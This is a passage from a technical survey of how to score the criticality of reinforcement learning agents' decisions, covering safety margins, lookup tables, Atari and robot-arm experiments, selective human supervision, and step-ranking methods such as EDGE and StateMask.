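Real errors are rarely uniformly random. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a hazard analysis method from engineering to trained agents, with a delivery drone as the example. It describes unsafe actions as often too large or too small, too early or too late, missing, or right in kind but wrong for the context. Its proposed tests include delaying the motors' response by up to five steps.

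On the walkway, the loss depends on the type of error. At distance 2, two random actions lower the expected reward by 25. A control that jams on Left for two steps lowers it by 100, and a motor that does not respond for two steps does not lower it at all. Independent random actions tend to cancel each other. If a paddle moves one unit up or down at random 16 times, it typically ends about 4 units from where it started, while a paddle stuck in one direction ends 16 units away. Random actions can therefore make a state look much safer than it is for an agent with a persistent fault.

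Ciftci and colleagues provide evidence that the direction of an error matters. They trained an adversary to make a robot arm fail its task by nudging the arm's commands within a small limit. They define the criticality of a moment as how much the worst nudge raises the expected chance of failure. To test this score, they disturbed the arm only at the highest-scoring 5% to 30% of steps, depending on the task. Across four simulated tasks, the adversary's nudges reduced the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points. Uniform random nudges within the same limit, at steps chosen by the same score, reduced it by 0 to 3 points.

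These random nudges are gentler than the random actions of Grushin and colleagues, which replace the agent's choice entirely, so the experiment does not test true criticality. It does show that a state can be robust to random errors but fragile to a particular one. It also supports measuring the effect of several errors in a row. When the arm had to stack one cube on another, random nudges at 5% of steps lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point, while nudges of the same size at every step lowered it from 72% to 24%.

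Simulating very large errors can also give misleading scores. In a task where the arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score from Ciftci and colleagues was highest while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. Best-minus-average and the variance measure of Karino and colleagues missed this phase and peaked later, during contact. Both are calculated over every possible command, including ones far from anything the robot would do. When Ciftci and colleagues used the scores to decide which moments a robot should practise most, average success over the four tasks was 61.5% with their score, 49.2% with variance and 46.0% with best-minus-average. Practising all moments equally gave 48.5%. Inaccurate estimates of the action values may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that small, plausible errors are better to simulate for a robot arm.

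The drawback of using an adversary is that it has to be trained well. In three of the four tasks, an adversary from halfway through training did no more damage at the steps it picked than the fully trained one did at steps picked at random. A uniform random action needs no training and works the same way for every agent, so it is well suited to comparing agents or checking proxies.

Like best-minus-average, however, true criticality depends on how the designer lists the actions. The Farama Foundation's version of *Pong* has six actions, since the player can stay still or move in either direction, each with or without pressing the fire button. Random choices keep the paddle still a third of the time, but would do so only a fifth of the time if the designer removed the option of firing without moving.

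The number of available actions also matters, because a random action matches the policy's own choice half the time on the walkway but only one time in 21 when there are 21 actions. For a single random action, dividing the criticality by the chance of choosing a different action gives the average loss when the action differs from the policy's choice. At the edge of the walkway, this loss is 100, compared with a criticality of 50. Longer sequences have no such simple correction, so the effect of, say, eight random actions is hard to compare between tasks.

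*Critical-State RL* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools over several turns, replaces the uniform average with an average under a reference policy. For a state to be critical, the best action must beat this average by some minimum amount, among other conditions. An engineer with records of past faults could choose random actions in a similar way, giving common errors more weight. However, errors missing from the records would get no weight, however disastrous they would be.

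### When the policy is the mistake

True criticality assumes that departing from the policy is the error. Suppose the walkway robot has learned to go Right at distances 2 and 3 but wrongly goes Left at distance 1. From distance 1 it falls at once and earns 0. If it takes one random action instead, it has an even chance of going Right, after which the policy takes it to the wall and it earns 100. Its expected return is 0 with the policy and 50 with the random action, so

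$$c(t,1) = 0 - 50 = -50$$

The criticality is 50 at distance 2, because a single slip leads to the position where the policy fails, and 0 at distance 3. A supervisor watching for high values would therefore see the lowest value on the walkway just before the robot steps off the edge.

Adding random actions makes criticality harder to interpret. At distance 2, the criticality for one, two and three random actions is 50, 25 and 50. The second action lowers it because it sometimes saves the robot from a mistake its own policy would make. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect policy can produce such reversals, and in Pong they found cases where 16 random actions were more likely than 32 to make one of their agents lose an extra point.

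To address the main problem, the researchers argue that the proxy score may still be high when the agent prefers the wrong action. An agent learns to prefer an action because it worked in similar situations. If the choice mattered a lot in those situations, the network should have learned this too, and its action values will be far apart even where its preferred action is wrong.

A supervisor can use the gap between an agent's value estimates to catch some of its mistakes but not others. If the robot at the edge estimates 100 for Left and 0 for Right, it has the values backwards and will fall, but the supervisor gets a warning because the gap is 100. If it has never learned that the edge is dangerous and estimates 100 for Left and 99 for Right, it will also fall, but the gap of 1 is too small to trigger a warning.

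Results from Beamrider, an Atari game in which the agent flies a ship and shoots at enemies, give some support to the reply. Grushin and colleagues checked how often the proxy's value just before the ship was destroyed was in the top 5% of all its values. This happened in 22% of cases for the APE-X agent and 47% for an agent trained with another method, A3C. A score unrelated to danger would be in the top 5% in about 5% of cases, so the proxy was clearly informative. But for both agents, it was outside the top 5% before most of the losses.

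This reply makes it harder to treat true criticality as a ground truth. When the proxy correctly warns of a fatal policy error, true criticality is low or negative, so comparing the two counts the warning as a false positive. Grushin and colleagues recognise this and leave a better definition to future work. Using an optimal policy as the baseline would solve the problem in the walkway example, because true criticality at the edge would be 50 whatever the robot has learned, but an optimal policy usually can't be found.

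A negative value means that the agent's policy did worse than random actions would have, so that moment is a good place to look for a fault. An analyst reviewing a finished episode should therefore examine strongly negative values as well as high ones, and can keep the best and worst returns from the random runs along with the average. At the edge of the walkway, ten runs would almost certainly include both a 100 and a 0, while the policy's own run earned 0. In a deterministic simulator, a random run that earns more than the policy proves that the agent had a better option.

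## Safety margins as the number of mistakes an agent can afford

True criticality is the average loss caused by a given number of random actions. A supervisor often knows instead how large a loss she could accept, and wants to know how many mistakes the agent can make before the loss exceeds that amount. Grushin and colleagues call this number of mistakes the safety margin, and the acceptable loss the tolerance, $\zeta$.

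The margin at step $t$ is the largest $n$ for which the true criticality stays within the tolerance, both for $n$ random actions and for every smaller number:

$$s(t,\zeta) = \max\{n : c(t,n') \le \zeta \ \text{ for every } n' = 0,1,\dots,n\}$$

If a single random action would cost more than $\zeta$ on average, the margin is 0.

With a tolerance of 20 on the walkway, the margin is 0 at distance 1, where one random action costs 50. At distance 2, one random action costs nothing and two cost 25, so the margin is 1. At distance 3, four cost 18.75 and five cost 28.1, so the margin is 4. Other tolerances give quite different numbers:

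| Tolerance | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

At a tolerance of 0, the margin is the number of moves that cannot make the robot fall, whatever their direction. At a tolerance of 50, even a robot at the edge has a margin of 2, because the user has accepted a 50% chance of a fall.

The condition on smaller numbers matters when extra random actions reduce the loss. At distance 2, the badly trained robot from the previous section, which goes Left at distance 1, loses 50 on average from one random action but only 25 from two random actions. If the tolerance is 30, only the loss from one random action exceeds it. The definition gives a margin of 0, which is sensible because the robot might make just one mistake.

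The same robot also shows that the margin has the same main weakness as true criticality. At distance 1, the robot's own policy is about to fail, so random actions cannot do worse. Its margin there is the entire remaining episode, whatever the tolerance, and is the largest on the walkway. Any practical use of margins therefore depends on the proxy score to warn of failures like this one, because the definition does not.

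### A limit on the average loss

The tolerance limits the mean loss, which can differ greatly from the loss in any one run. At distance 3, four random actions produce a mean loss of 18.75 points because the robot falls and loses all 100 points in 18.75% of runs and loses nothing in the rest. A user who chose a tolerance of 20 because she was unwilling to lose more than 20 points would therefore still have an 18.75% chance of losing 100.

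She can allow for this when choosing the tolerance. If random actions never improve the result, then by Markov's inequality the chance of losing at least $L$ points is at most $\zeta/L$. To keep the chance of losing 100 points at or below 1%, she needs a tolerance of 1, which reduces the margin at distance 3 from 4 to 2. The inequality doesn't apply if random actions sometimes help, because gains in some runs can offset large losses in others when the program takes the mean. It would be safer to limit the chance of a large loss directly. The program can estimate that chance from the same simulation runs by counting how many ended in a large loss.

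The margin also overstates the number of real mistakes an agent can tolerate, because some of the random actions it counts are ones the policy would have chosen anyway.

Margins are also hard to compare between tasks, because acting randomly does much more damage in some environments than in others. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) rejects the score of a randomly acting agent as a reference point for this reason. In Minecraft, a game about building and exploring, such an agent would almost certainly have little effect on its surroundings. A margin of 32 in a task like this may mean only that random moves achieve nothing, good or bad, even though a program that deliberately tore down a building could do plenty of damage in 32 steps.

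### Preparing a lookup table

During operation, a supervisor reads the margin from a table that Grushin and colleagues prepare in advance by simulation. They run each episode to the end and record the proxy score at every step. They then pick one step and measure its true criticality, which is the loss caused by random actions, for six numbers of actions from 1 to 32. Each of the 1,000 episodes per agent yields one proxy score and six measurements of true criticality.

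Most steps have very low proxy scores, so random picks alone would produce hardly any high scores. In half the episodes, they therefore choose the step whose score is furthest from any score already collected. For example, if they have the scores 1, 4 and 9, and a new episode has steps scoring 4.2 and 6.5, they take the one scoring 6.5. In the other half they pick at random, which produces the many low-scoring steps they need to find false negatives.

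Next, for each number of random actions, they plot the measured loss against the proxy score. They smooth the plot using kernel density estimation, which replaces each point with a bell-shaped bump. Each bump's standard deviation is about a third of that of the data. They then rescale each narrow vertical strip of the plot to add up to 1, so that it approximates the distribution of true criticality among moments with roughly the same proxy score.

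In each strip they find the 95th percentile of the loss, $b(p,n)$. When the agent takes $n$ random actions at moments with proxy score $p$, about 95% of the losses are no larger than this value. For each $n$, these values form a curve that should rise with the proxy score, but noisy data sometimes makes it dip. Where it dips, they replace the lower value with the highest value at any lower proxy score. This can only raise the curve, so it makes the margins more cautious.

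The estimated margin is then

$$\hat{s}(p,\zeta) = \max\{n \in S \cup \{0\} : b(p,n') \le \zeta \ \text{ for every } n' \in S \text{ with } n' \le n\}$$

where $S$ is the set of tested numbers, here 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Once the simulations are finished, a computer can produce the table of margins in seconds. During operation it only has to calculate the proxy score and look up the entry for the user's tolerance.

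### What the 95% covers

In their 2023 paper, Grushin and colleagues described the margin as the number of random actions an agent can take before there is a 5% or greater chance that its expected future reward falls by more than the tolerance. The 5% refers to moments, and the loss at each moment is an average over many runs, so the 5% is not the chance that a run goes badly. At distance 3 on the walkway, for example, four random actions lead to a fall 18.75% of the time, but the average loss is still within a tolerance of 20.

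The exceptions can also all come from the same kind of situation. Suppose the walkway robot starts equally often at each distance, and the proxy is the gap between its best and worst action values. It is 100 at distance 1 and 0 at distances 2 and 3, so the table has one entry for both of those distances. The robot walks straight to the wall and stays there, so only about 3% of the moments with a score of 0 are at distance 2. The 95th percentile therefore reflects distance 3, and with a tolerance of 20 the table gives a margin of 4 for both. At distance 2 the true margin is 1, and four random actions would reduce the reward by 37.5. The table meets its 95% target for moments with a score of 0, but it is wrong every time the robot is at distance 2.

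If more than 5% of those moments were at distance 2, that position would set the percentile instead, and the robot would have a margin of 1 even against the wall. Grushin and colleagues mention this effect as a drawback of proxies with many false negatives, since the margins become too small and safe situations look dangerous. The walkway example shows that the effect begins only when false negatives make up more than 5% of the moments with a given score.

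A better proxy would distinguish between the two positions. Grushin and colleagues observe that existing proxies give the same score regardless of the number of random actions, and that most use only the current observation. They suggest proxies that look ahead using a learned model of the environment, or training a network to predict margins from a large set of measured criticalities.

### Errors in the table

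With a limited number of episodes, a curve meant to cover 95% of moments will cover somewhat more or fewer. Grushin and colleagues call the shortfall percentile error. If the curve covers only 92%, the error is 0.03. A negative error means the curve covers more than 95%, so the margins are more cautious than necessary.

The error depends on how many measured moments lie near a given proxy score. If there are $D$ of them and the curve's actual coverage is $\beta^*$, then with 95% confidence the shortfall is at most about

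$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\beta^*(1-\beta^*)}{D}}$$

By a deliberately low estimate, the Atari experiments had only 35 to 51 moments near any one score. This limits the error to 0.08 to 0.10, so a nominal 95% could be as low as 85%. Grushin and colleagues treat these figures as very rough. Halving the limit would take about four times as many episodes.

The shortage of data is worse at stricter confidence levels. The 2023 paper suggested that a user worried about false negatives might prefer a 99% level. With 40 moments near a score, the expected number above the 99th percentile is only 0.4, so the curve would depend mostly on the shape of the smoothing bumps. Grushin and colleagues left a detailed study of levels above 95% to future work.

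Gaps between the tested numbers also cause errors. An agent with a true margin of 3 gets an estimate of 2, and one with a true margin of 31 gets 16. These estimates err on the safe side because they are too low. But if criticality falls as the number of random actions rises, the estimate can be too high. Suppose the criticality of three random actions exceeds the tolerance and that of four does not. The true margin is 2, but a table that skips 3 gives 4.

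Such reversals affected the table for the APE-X agent in Pong. Its curve for 32 random actions was almost always below its curve for 16, and at some high proxy scores it was also below the curve for 8. Grushin and colleagues found that the random actions could temporarily "confuse" the agent, so that it lost a second point after it was back in control. In such cases they recommend testing more numbers of random actions, for example every number from 1 to 32, which would mean measuring more than five times as many values.

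Grushin and colleagues never picked moments from the last 32 steps of an episode, so the table also lacks measurements from just before a game ends.

### The Pong and Beamrider tests

The two Pong agents, one trained with APE-X and one with A3C, played almost perfectly, winning by more than 20 points on average out of a possible 21. The two Beamrider agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, an intermediate level. The proxy was the difference between the best and worst action values for APE-X and the log-probability gap for A3C.

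For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action rarely did much harm unless the proxy score was above 5, while sixteen random actions did noticeable harm even at a score of 1. The measurements varied widely, and many moments with the highest scores had a true criticality of about 0 for up to four random actions. These false alarms barely affect the 95th percentile curve, because it depends on the moments at each score when random actions do the most harm. But they mean that an agent with a small estimated margin is often in less danger than the margin suggests.

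An agent that plays well can still have a poor proxy. In Pong, the A3C agent hardly ever lost a point, but its network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with scores between 4 and 8. This made the curve for four random actions uneven. Forcing the curves to rise is meant to limit flaws of this kind.

Grushin and colleagues fitted the percentile curves to one part of the data and tested them on 200 held-back moments. Across the four agents and six different numbers of random actions, the percentile error ranged from −0.050 to +0.020, so the curves covered between 93% and 100% of the held-back moments. Coverage was below 95% in 6 of the 24 cases, but these shortfalls are not surprising, because with 200 test moments chance can easily shift coverage by 3 percentage points. For one agent, every curve was too conservative, covering at least 97%.

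This is good evidence that the method's average coverage is close to the stated level. It is weaker evidence about coverage at any particular proxy score, because the check pools all 200 moments. A curve that is too low at high scores and too high at low scores could still pass.

Correct coverage would be of little use if margins did not shrink when the agent was in trouble. Grushin and colleagues therefore recorded the estimated margins in 100 Beamrider episodes at one, two and four steps before the ship's destruction. They did not repeat this in Pong, where the agents rarely lost points. The average margins were as follows:

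| Tolerance | Agent | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below their usual level at all three points, though they were lower four steps before destruction than two steps before. The APE-X agent's margins gave much less warning. They were close to average at both tolerances four steps before destruction and fell clearly only in the last two steps.

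At each tolerance, the APE-X agent's margin one step before destruction was the same in all 100 episodes, as was the A3C agent's margin two steps before. This is partly because an estimated margin can take only seven values. The game was also deterministic, and the agents may have repeatedly died in similar ways. If so, the 100 episodes amount to fewer than 100 independent tests.

### Could supervising 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

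Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. They base this on the A3C agent in Beamrider, where 47% of deaths followed a proxy score in the agent's top 5%. The corresponding figure for the APE-X agent was 22%, so by the same reasoning supervision could prevent only about a fifth of its errors.

The paper describes the 47% as the share of losses within the lowest 5% of safety margins, but the comparison used proxy scores. The table that converts scores into margins never assigns a larger margin to a higher score, so margins can't rank an agent's moments any better than the proxy does. They also lose some of the ranking, because many different scores share one margin. At the lower tolerance, for example, the APE-X agent had a margin of 0 one step before every death, although its score at that step was usually outside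 the top 5%. More than 5% of all its moments must therefore have had a margin of 0, and a supervisor who saw only the margins could not have picked out the most critical 5%. The 47% is evidence for the log-probability gap, rather than the margins, as a warning signal. The margins help interpret the score in terms of mistakes and losses.

The warning also comes very late. The 47% and 22% refer to the last step before the ship is destroyed. Atari agents commonly choose an action every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second, so one step would last about a fifteenth of a second. Four steps would take about a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal. The timing would matter less for a shipping agent that makes a decision every few hours, but the experiments don't show whether the proxy would work as well there.

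A high score before a death also does not show that anyone could have prevented the death. By the last step the ship may have been beyond saving, like a Pong paddle that is too far from the ball. To find out, a researcher could reload each game in the simulator a few steps before the death, try other actions and count how often the ship survives. This would show how many of the deaths a perfect supervisor could have prevented. A real supervisor would prevent fewer, since she would have to recognise the better action in time.

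Reviewing 5% of decisions could take more than 5% of a supervisor's time. At fifteen steps per second, an alarm on one step in twenty would sound every 1.3 seconds on average, though the alarms might come in clusters. She would also need to have followed the game beforehand to understand each alarm. In an episode of 2,000 steps that ends in a single death, 100 steps would trigger the alarm. At the A3C agent's rate, the last step before the death would be one of those 100 about half the time. That is roughly one useful alarm in 200, unless some of the others give earlier warning of the same danger.

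The table leaves out the highest proxy scores, where a supervisor would most want a reliable margin. Grushin and colleagues removed the 5% of their collected moments with the highest scores because the data there were sparse and noisy. They had collected extra high-scoring moments, so scores in the removed range are probably rarer than 5% in ordinary play. A supervisor could treat any score above the table's range as an alarm, but would have no measured safety margin for it.

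Nobody acted as a supervisor in these experiments. Grushin and colleagues list a study with human teams as future work, along with a test of whether margins from a simulator stay accurate in the real world.

Research on training gives some indirect support for selective supervision. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent asks a human for help only in certain states. The demonstrations it collected this way were at least as informative as those from continuous human supervision. But the help was meant to improve the policy. Failing to ask for help in training loses a chance to learn, which is less serious than the crash that could follow if a deployed truck failed to ask.

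Some of these methods also use signals that would complement the proxy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a 2022 method that requests help when a state is unfamiliar to a group of policies or when a learned estimate of the chance of success is too low. It sets its thresholds according to how often it is allowed to interrupt the human. Unfamiliarity could help catch dangers an agent has never learned about.

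### Displaying the whole range of tolerances

*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) extended safety margins to another kind of Beamrider agent, based on MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The proxy was the difference in predicted reward between the policy's action and the worst available one.

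They also changed what the user sees. Choosing a single tolerance in advance is awkward, so their display shows the margin for every tolerance at the agent's current proxy score. The user can then work backwards and see how large a loss she would have to accept before the agent could afford a given number of random actions. Woods and colleagues illustrate this with four scenes:

| Scene | Proxy score | Tolerance for a margin of 4 | Tolerance for a margin of 16 |
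|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate concerns | 2.95 | 101 | 184 |
| Obstacle off the grid lines | 20.87 | 172 | 374 |
| Obstacle approaching from the left | 23.4 | 220 | 440 |
| Obstacle approaching from the right | 28.7 | 326 | 504 |

The proxy score in the last scene is about ten times as high as in the calm one, but the tolerance needed for a margin of 4 is only about three times as high. A user who treated the raw score as a measure of danger would overestimate the difference between the two scenes. Even the calm scene carries some risk, since she would have to accept an average loss of 101 points for four random actions.

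These losses are in game points because Woods and colleagues deliberately left the rewards unscaled. They estimate that a reasonably skilled Beamrider agent can expect up to 800 points of discounted reward, so a loss of 326 is about 40% of that maximum. The tolerances of 0.5 and 1.0 in the earlier tests are harder to relate to the agents' game scores of 7,000. Software for training Atari agents often reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1. If that happened here, a tolerance of 1 would correspond to roughly one enemy ship, regardless of its point value in the game.

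For users, this display seems better than a single margin, but the evidence for it is still limited to the four scenes. Woods and colleagues repeat the 47% figure from the earlier A3C agent, and they too left trials with people to future work.

### Counting the worst mistakes instead of random ones

*Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a measure related to the safety margin that doesn't involve averages. It trains an agent to play nine browser games from screenshots, with a hand-written expert program for each game as the teacher. At each step it measures the "slack", the largest number of consecutive worst actions after which the expert could still take over and keep the game going for a fixed time. Here, the worst action means the opposite of what the expert would do, such as leaving a key alone when the expert would press it.

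If the expert on the walkway always goes Right, the slack is 0, 1 and 2 at distances 1, 2 and 3. These are also the margins for a tolerance of 0. At distance 3, the slack is half the margin for a tolerance of 20, because three moves to the left always make the robot fall, while four random moves usually don't.

Zhou and colleagues used the slack to make the agent concentrate on the steps that matter most. They gave each training step the weight

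$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{\beta}{1+\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the slack and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the effect. A step with no slack gets the full extra weight, and a step with a slack of 1 gets half of it. If the game is already lost, the step gets no extra weight. With these weights the agent succeeded in 57.8% of episodes over 45 tasks, and without them in 40.6%.

The benefit varied a lot between games. The agent succeeded in 77.5% of Pac-Man episodes with the weights and 40.0% without them. In Edge Surf, its success rate was 60.0% either way, and in Temple Run 2 it did slightly better without the weights. Each figure comes from 40 episodes, so small differences mean little. The overall result shows that a count of tolerable mistakes can identify steps worth learning from. This result is also a more practical test of the measure than any the Atari margins have had.

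Slack also works when the agent's own policy is wrong. Because the expert takes over after the mistakes, a robot that is about to walk off the edge has a slack of 0 there, while its true safety margin would be the whole episode. A supervisor deciding when to take control needs to know how much longer she can wait and still rescue the situation, and slack is closer to that than the true safety margin is. She would have to recover about as well as the expert program, which reads the game's internal state and reacts within a twentieth of a second.

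The method requires someone to write an expert for every task, and the expert's opposite is not always the worst action. When the expert steers left round an obstacle, failing to steer may be less harmful than steering right into something else. Slack also depends only on whether the game continues, so a mistake that loses half the points without ending the game does not reduce slack.

Both slack and the Atari margins depend on a simulator that can replay the same moment many times. Ciftci and colleagues did without one on a real robot arm by training their adversary during ordinary attempts at the task, 50 for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Their score reflects how much harm a small error could do, not the number of mistakes, but it can still show that a success had little margin. In one successful demonstration with a high average score, the top cube was barely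 balanced on the edge of the one below, while in another with a low average score it sat safely in the middle.

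## Learning from past episodes which steps decided the result

An analyst with thousands of recorded episodes could train a model once and use it to score the steps of any new episode, which would take less computation than simulating every moment many times. Some researchers trained models to predict an episode's result and then checked which steps the prediction depended on. Others made the agent act randomly at many different steps and trained a model to identify where this reduced the reward. Most of this work appeared between 2020 and 2024 and used games.

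### Predicting the result

In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the final reward from the states and actions of an episode. It does not need access to the agent's own network. The model reduces each step $t$ to a single number, $f_t$, taking into account how similar the steps and episodes are to one another. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \varepsilon$$

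The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model converts similar sums into probabilities. In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 57 is equally important in every game. Sharing weights makes sense only if the agent's games tend to unfold similarly. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues start with the generally important steps and add those that correlate strongly with them.

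Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, present the Deep State Identifier, which uses no action data. One network predicts the return from video frames, and a second gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the weighted frames to predict the return well and keeps the total weight small. It also inverts the weights and pushes the leftover frames to predict the return badly, which discourages the second network from missing informative frames.

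They tested it in a grid maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Measured against critical frames labelled by people, its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 80%, compared with 69% without the penalties on total weight and leftover frames. The network also learned some context, giving frames around the opening of an ordinary door a weight of 0.81 if the agent was carrying the key and 0.67 if it was not.

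A step that predicts the result may not have caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps make the loss easy to predict, but the paddle was already out of position, so the choice that lost the point probably came earlier. The Deep State Identifier has the same limitation, because a video does not show what would have happened after a different action.

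### Replacing as many actions as possible

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, looked for causes by changing the agent's actions. They trained a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The mask should replace many actions while leaving the expected return unchanged:

$$\min_\theta \left|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_\theta)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

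Here $\eta(\pi)$ is the agent's expected return over a whole episode, and $\eta(\pi_\theta)$ is its expected return with the mask in place. $m_t$ is 1 if the mask replaces the action at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the minimum share of actions the mask must replace. Training adjusts only the mask's parameters, $\theta$, not the agent. A step's importance is the probability that the mask does not replace the action at that step.

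Before training, a program plays 500 games without the mask to estimate $\eta(\pi)$. Each training round then goes as follows:

1. The program plays a set number of steps. At each one, the mask reads the state and outputs a probability of replacing the action, and the program draws a 0 or a 1 accordingly. On a 0 it plays the agent's action, and on a 1 it plays a random action that differs from the agent's.
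2. It estimates from the rewards whether each 0 or 1 led to a higher or lower return than usual for that state.
3. It adjusts the mask slightly, making the choices with better returns more likely and adding a bonus for replacing actions.
4. It checks whether the masked agent is about to overshoot. If the agent normally earns 90 and the masked agent earned 50, the predicted new return must stay just below 130, or the gap could grow. When the prediction breaks this limit, a multiplier rises. Once the multiplier exceeds 1, training favours choices with worse returns.

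Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between the two returns cannot grow from one round to the next. One condition is that the masked agent begins the round earning no more than the original. The algorithm meets the other conditions approximately. The gap shrank steadily in all ten games they tried.

In five of those games they set the bonus for replacing actions to zero, so a mask that replaced nothing would have been a perfect solution. The scores can still be informative, because the mask is trained to keep an action only where replacing it changes the return.

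### Testing a ranking with random actions

Guo and colleagues also introduced the usual test of such rankings, called a fidelity test. It takes the top-ranked steps of a recorded episode, for example the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. A program replays the episode up to that run, plays random actions until the run ends, and lets the agent finish the game. If the final reward changes by $d$, the score is

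$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the length of the run and $L$ is the length of the episode. A higher score is better in this version, from StateMask; EDGE used the opposite sign. Doubling the change in reward improves the score as much as halving the length of the run.

EDGE scored best in Pong and in two contests between simulated robots: You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out. The other methods tested included saliency methods applied to an ordinary prediction network, and networks with built-in weights for each step. StateMask later outscored EDGE and two value-based methods in all ten games tested, over 500 episodes per game.

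The papers show these scores only as charts, but a related experiment gives figures. Cheng and colleagues made the agent act randomly at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The agent's win rate changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
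| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask did best in every row, but some of the baselines it was compared with were weak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the state-value baseline to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both used gaps between action values. In Pong, state value is probably highest when the point is nearly won, which may explain why that baseline hardly lowered the win rate. The lazy gap (the best action value minus the average) is a fairer stand-in for Huang and colleagues' method.

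The results also depend on the setup. EDGE lowered the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35 points in its own paper, where the attack targeted 30 steps per game, but by 2.6 points in this comparison. With 30% of steps randomised, all four methods lowered the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points.

Neither paper's attack experiment included randomly chosen steps for comparison. Liu and colleagues did include them, and found that random actions at 30 randomly chosen frames cut the win rates of several Pong agents by 50 to 63 points. When their detector chose the frames, win rates of unfamiliar agents fell by only 31 to 40 points if they had trained it on recordings of a single agent, but by 77 to 85 points if they had trained it on several.

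### Finding the steps that a ranking missed

The fidelity test penalises false alarms but does not always penalise false negatives. If an episode has five decisive steps and a method ranks one of them first and the other four last, the method can still get an excellent score. The rule about unbroken runs can also leave out the top-ranked step if that step stands alone and less important steps form a longer run. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs per episode.

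*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a complementary test, in which disturbing the low-ranked steps should change the result little. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues had already used a test of this kind in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020). They kept the agent's own actions in the top-ranked states and replaced the rest with a default action, usually a repeat of the previous one. They counted how many states needed the agent's own actions to recover 90% of the original reward. A ranking that misses important states does badly on this test, because the default action replaces the agent's own in those states.

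The ranking comes from playing many games with the default action in a random selection of states. For each state, the method counts how often games succeeded and failed with the agent's action and with the default one, then combines the counts using formulas that programmers use to locate bugs. In Pong, the agent's action had to be kept in only 21% of states, compared with 79% for a random ranking. Those states came up often, so the agent still chose 42% of the actions.

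In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the agent never recovered 90% of its reward. Pouget and colleagues explain that too many states had not appeared in the episodes used to build the ranking. The method ranks such states last, so it can miss important ones in unfamiliar situations.

Cheng and colleagues ran a version of the complementary test by comparing returns with and without the mask. The difference averaged 5.2% over the ten games and was largest in DouDizhu, at 15%. Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how many actions the mask replaced, because replacing none would give a difference of 0%.

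McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the bug-finding formulas with a direct estimate of each decision's effect on reward:

$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\right]$$

The first term is the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent takes action $a_t$ at step $t$. The second is the average return if it takes a random action $a'$ at that step instead. In a deterministic task, the difference between them equals $\gamma^t$ times the true criticality for one random action, so later decisions count for less.

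In 20 grid mazes with pools of lava, this ranking did about as well as the earlier one. That is not surprising, because Pouget and colleagues also chose at random where to override the agent. Their counts therefore reflect the effects of its decisions too, although McNamee and Chockler call the earlier method non-causal.

### When one step can make up for another

A walkway robot that starts at distance 2 can safely go Left on its first move or its second, but not on both. A method that changes one move at a time gives both moves a score of 0. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work.

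Changing several moves in the same run reveals the danger. Suppose a program changes each of the two moves to Left with a probability of one half. The robot falls when both moves change, so it falls in half the runs in which the first move changed and in none of the others. The same is true of the second move, so both moves get some of the blame.

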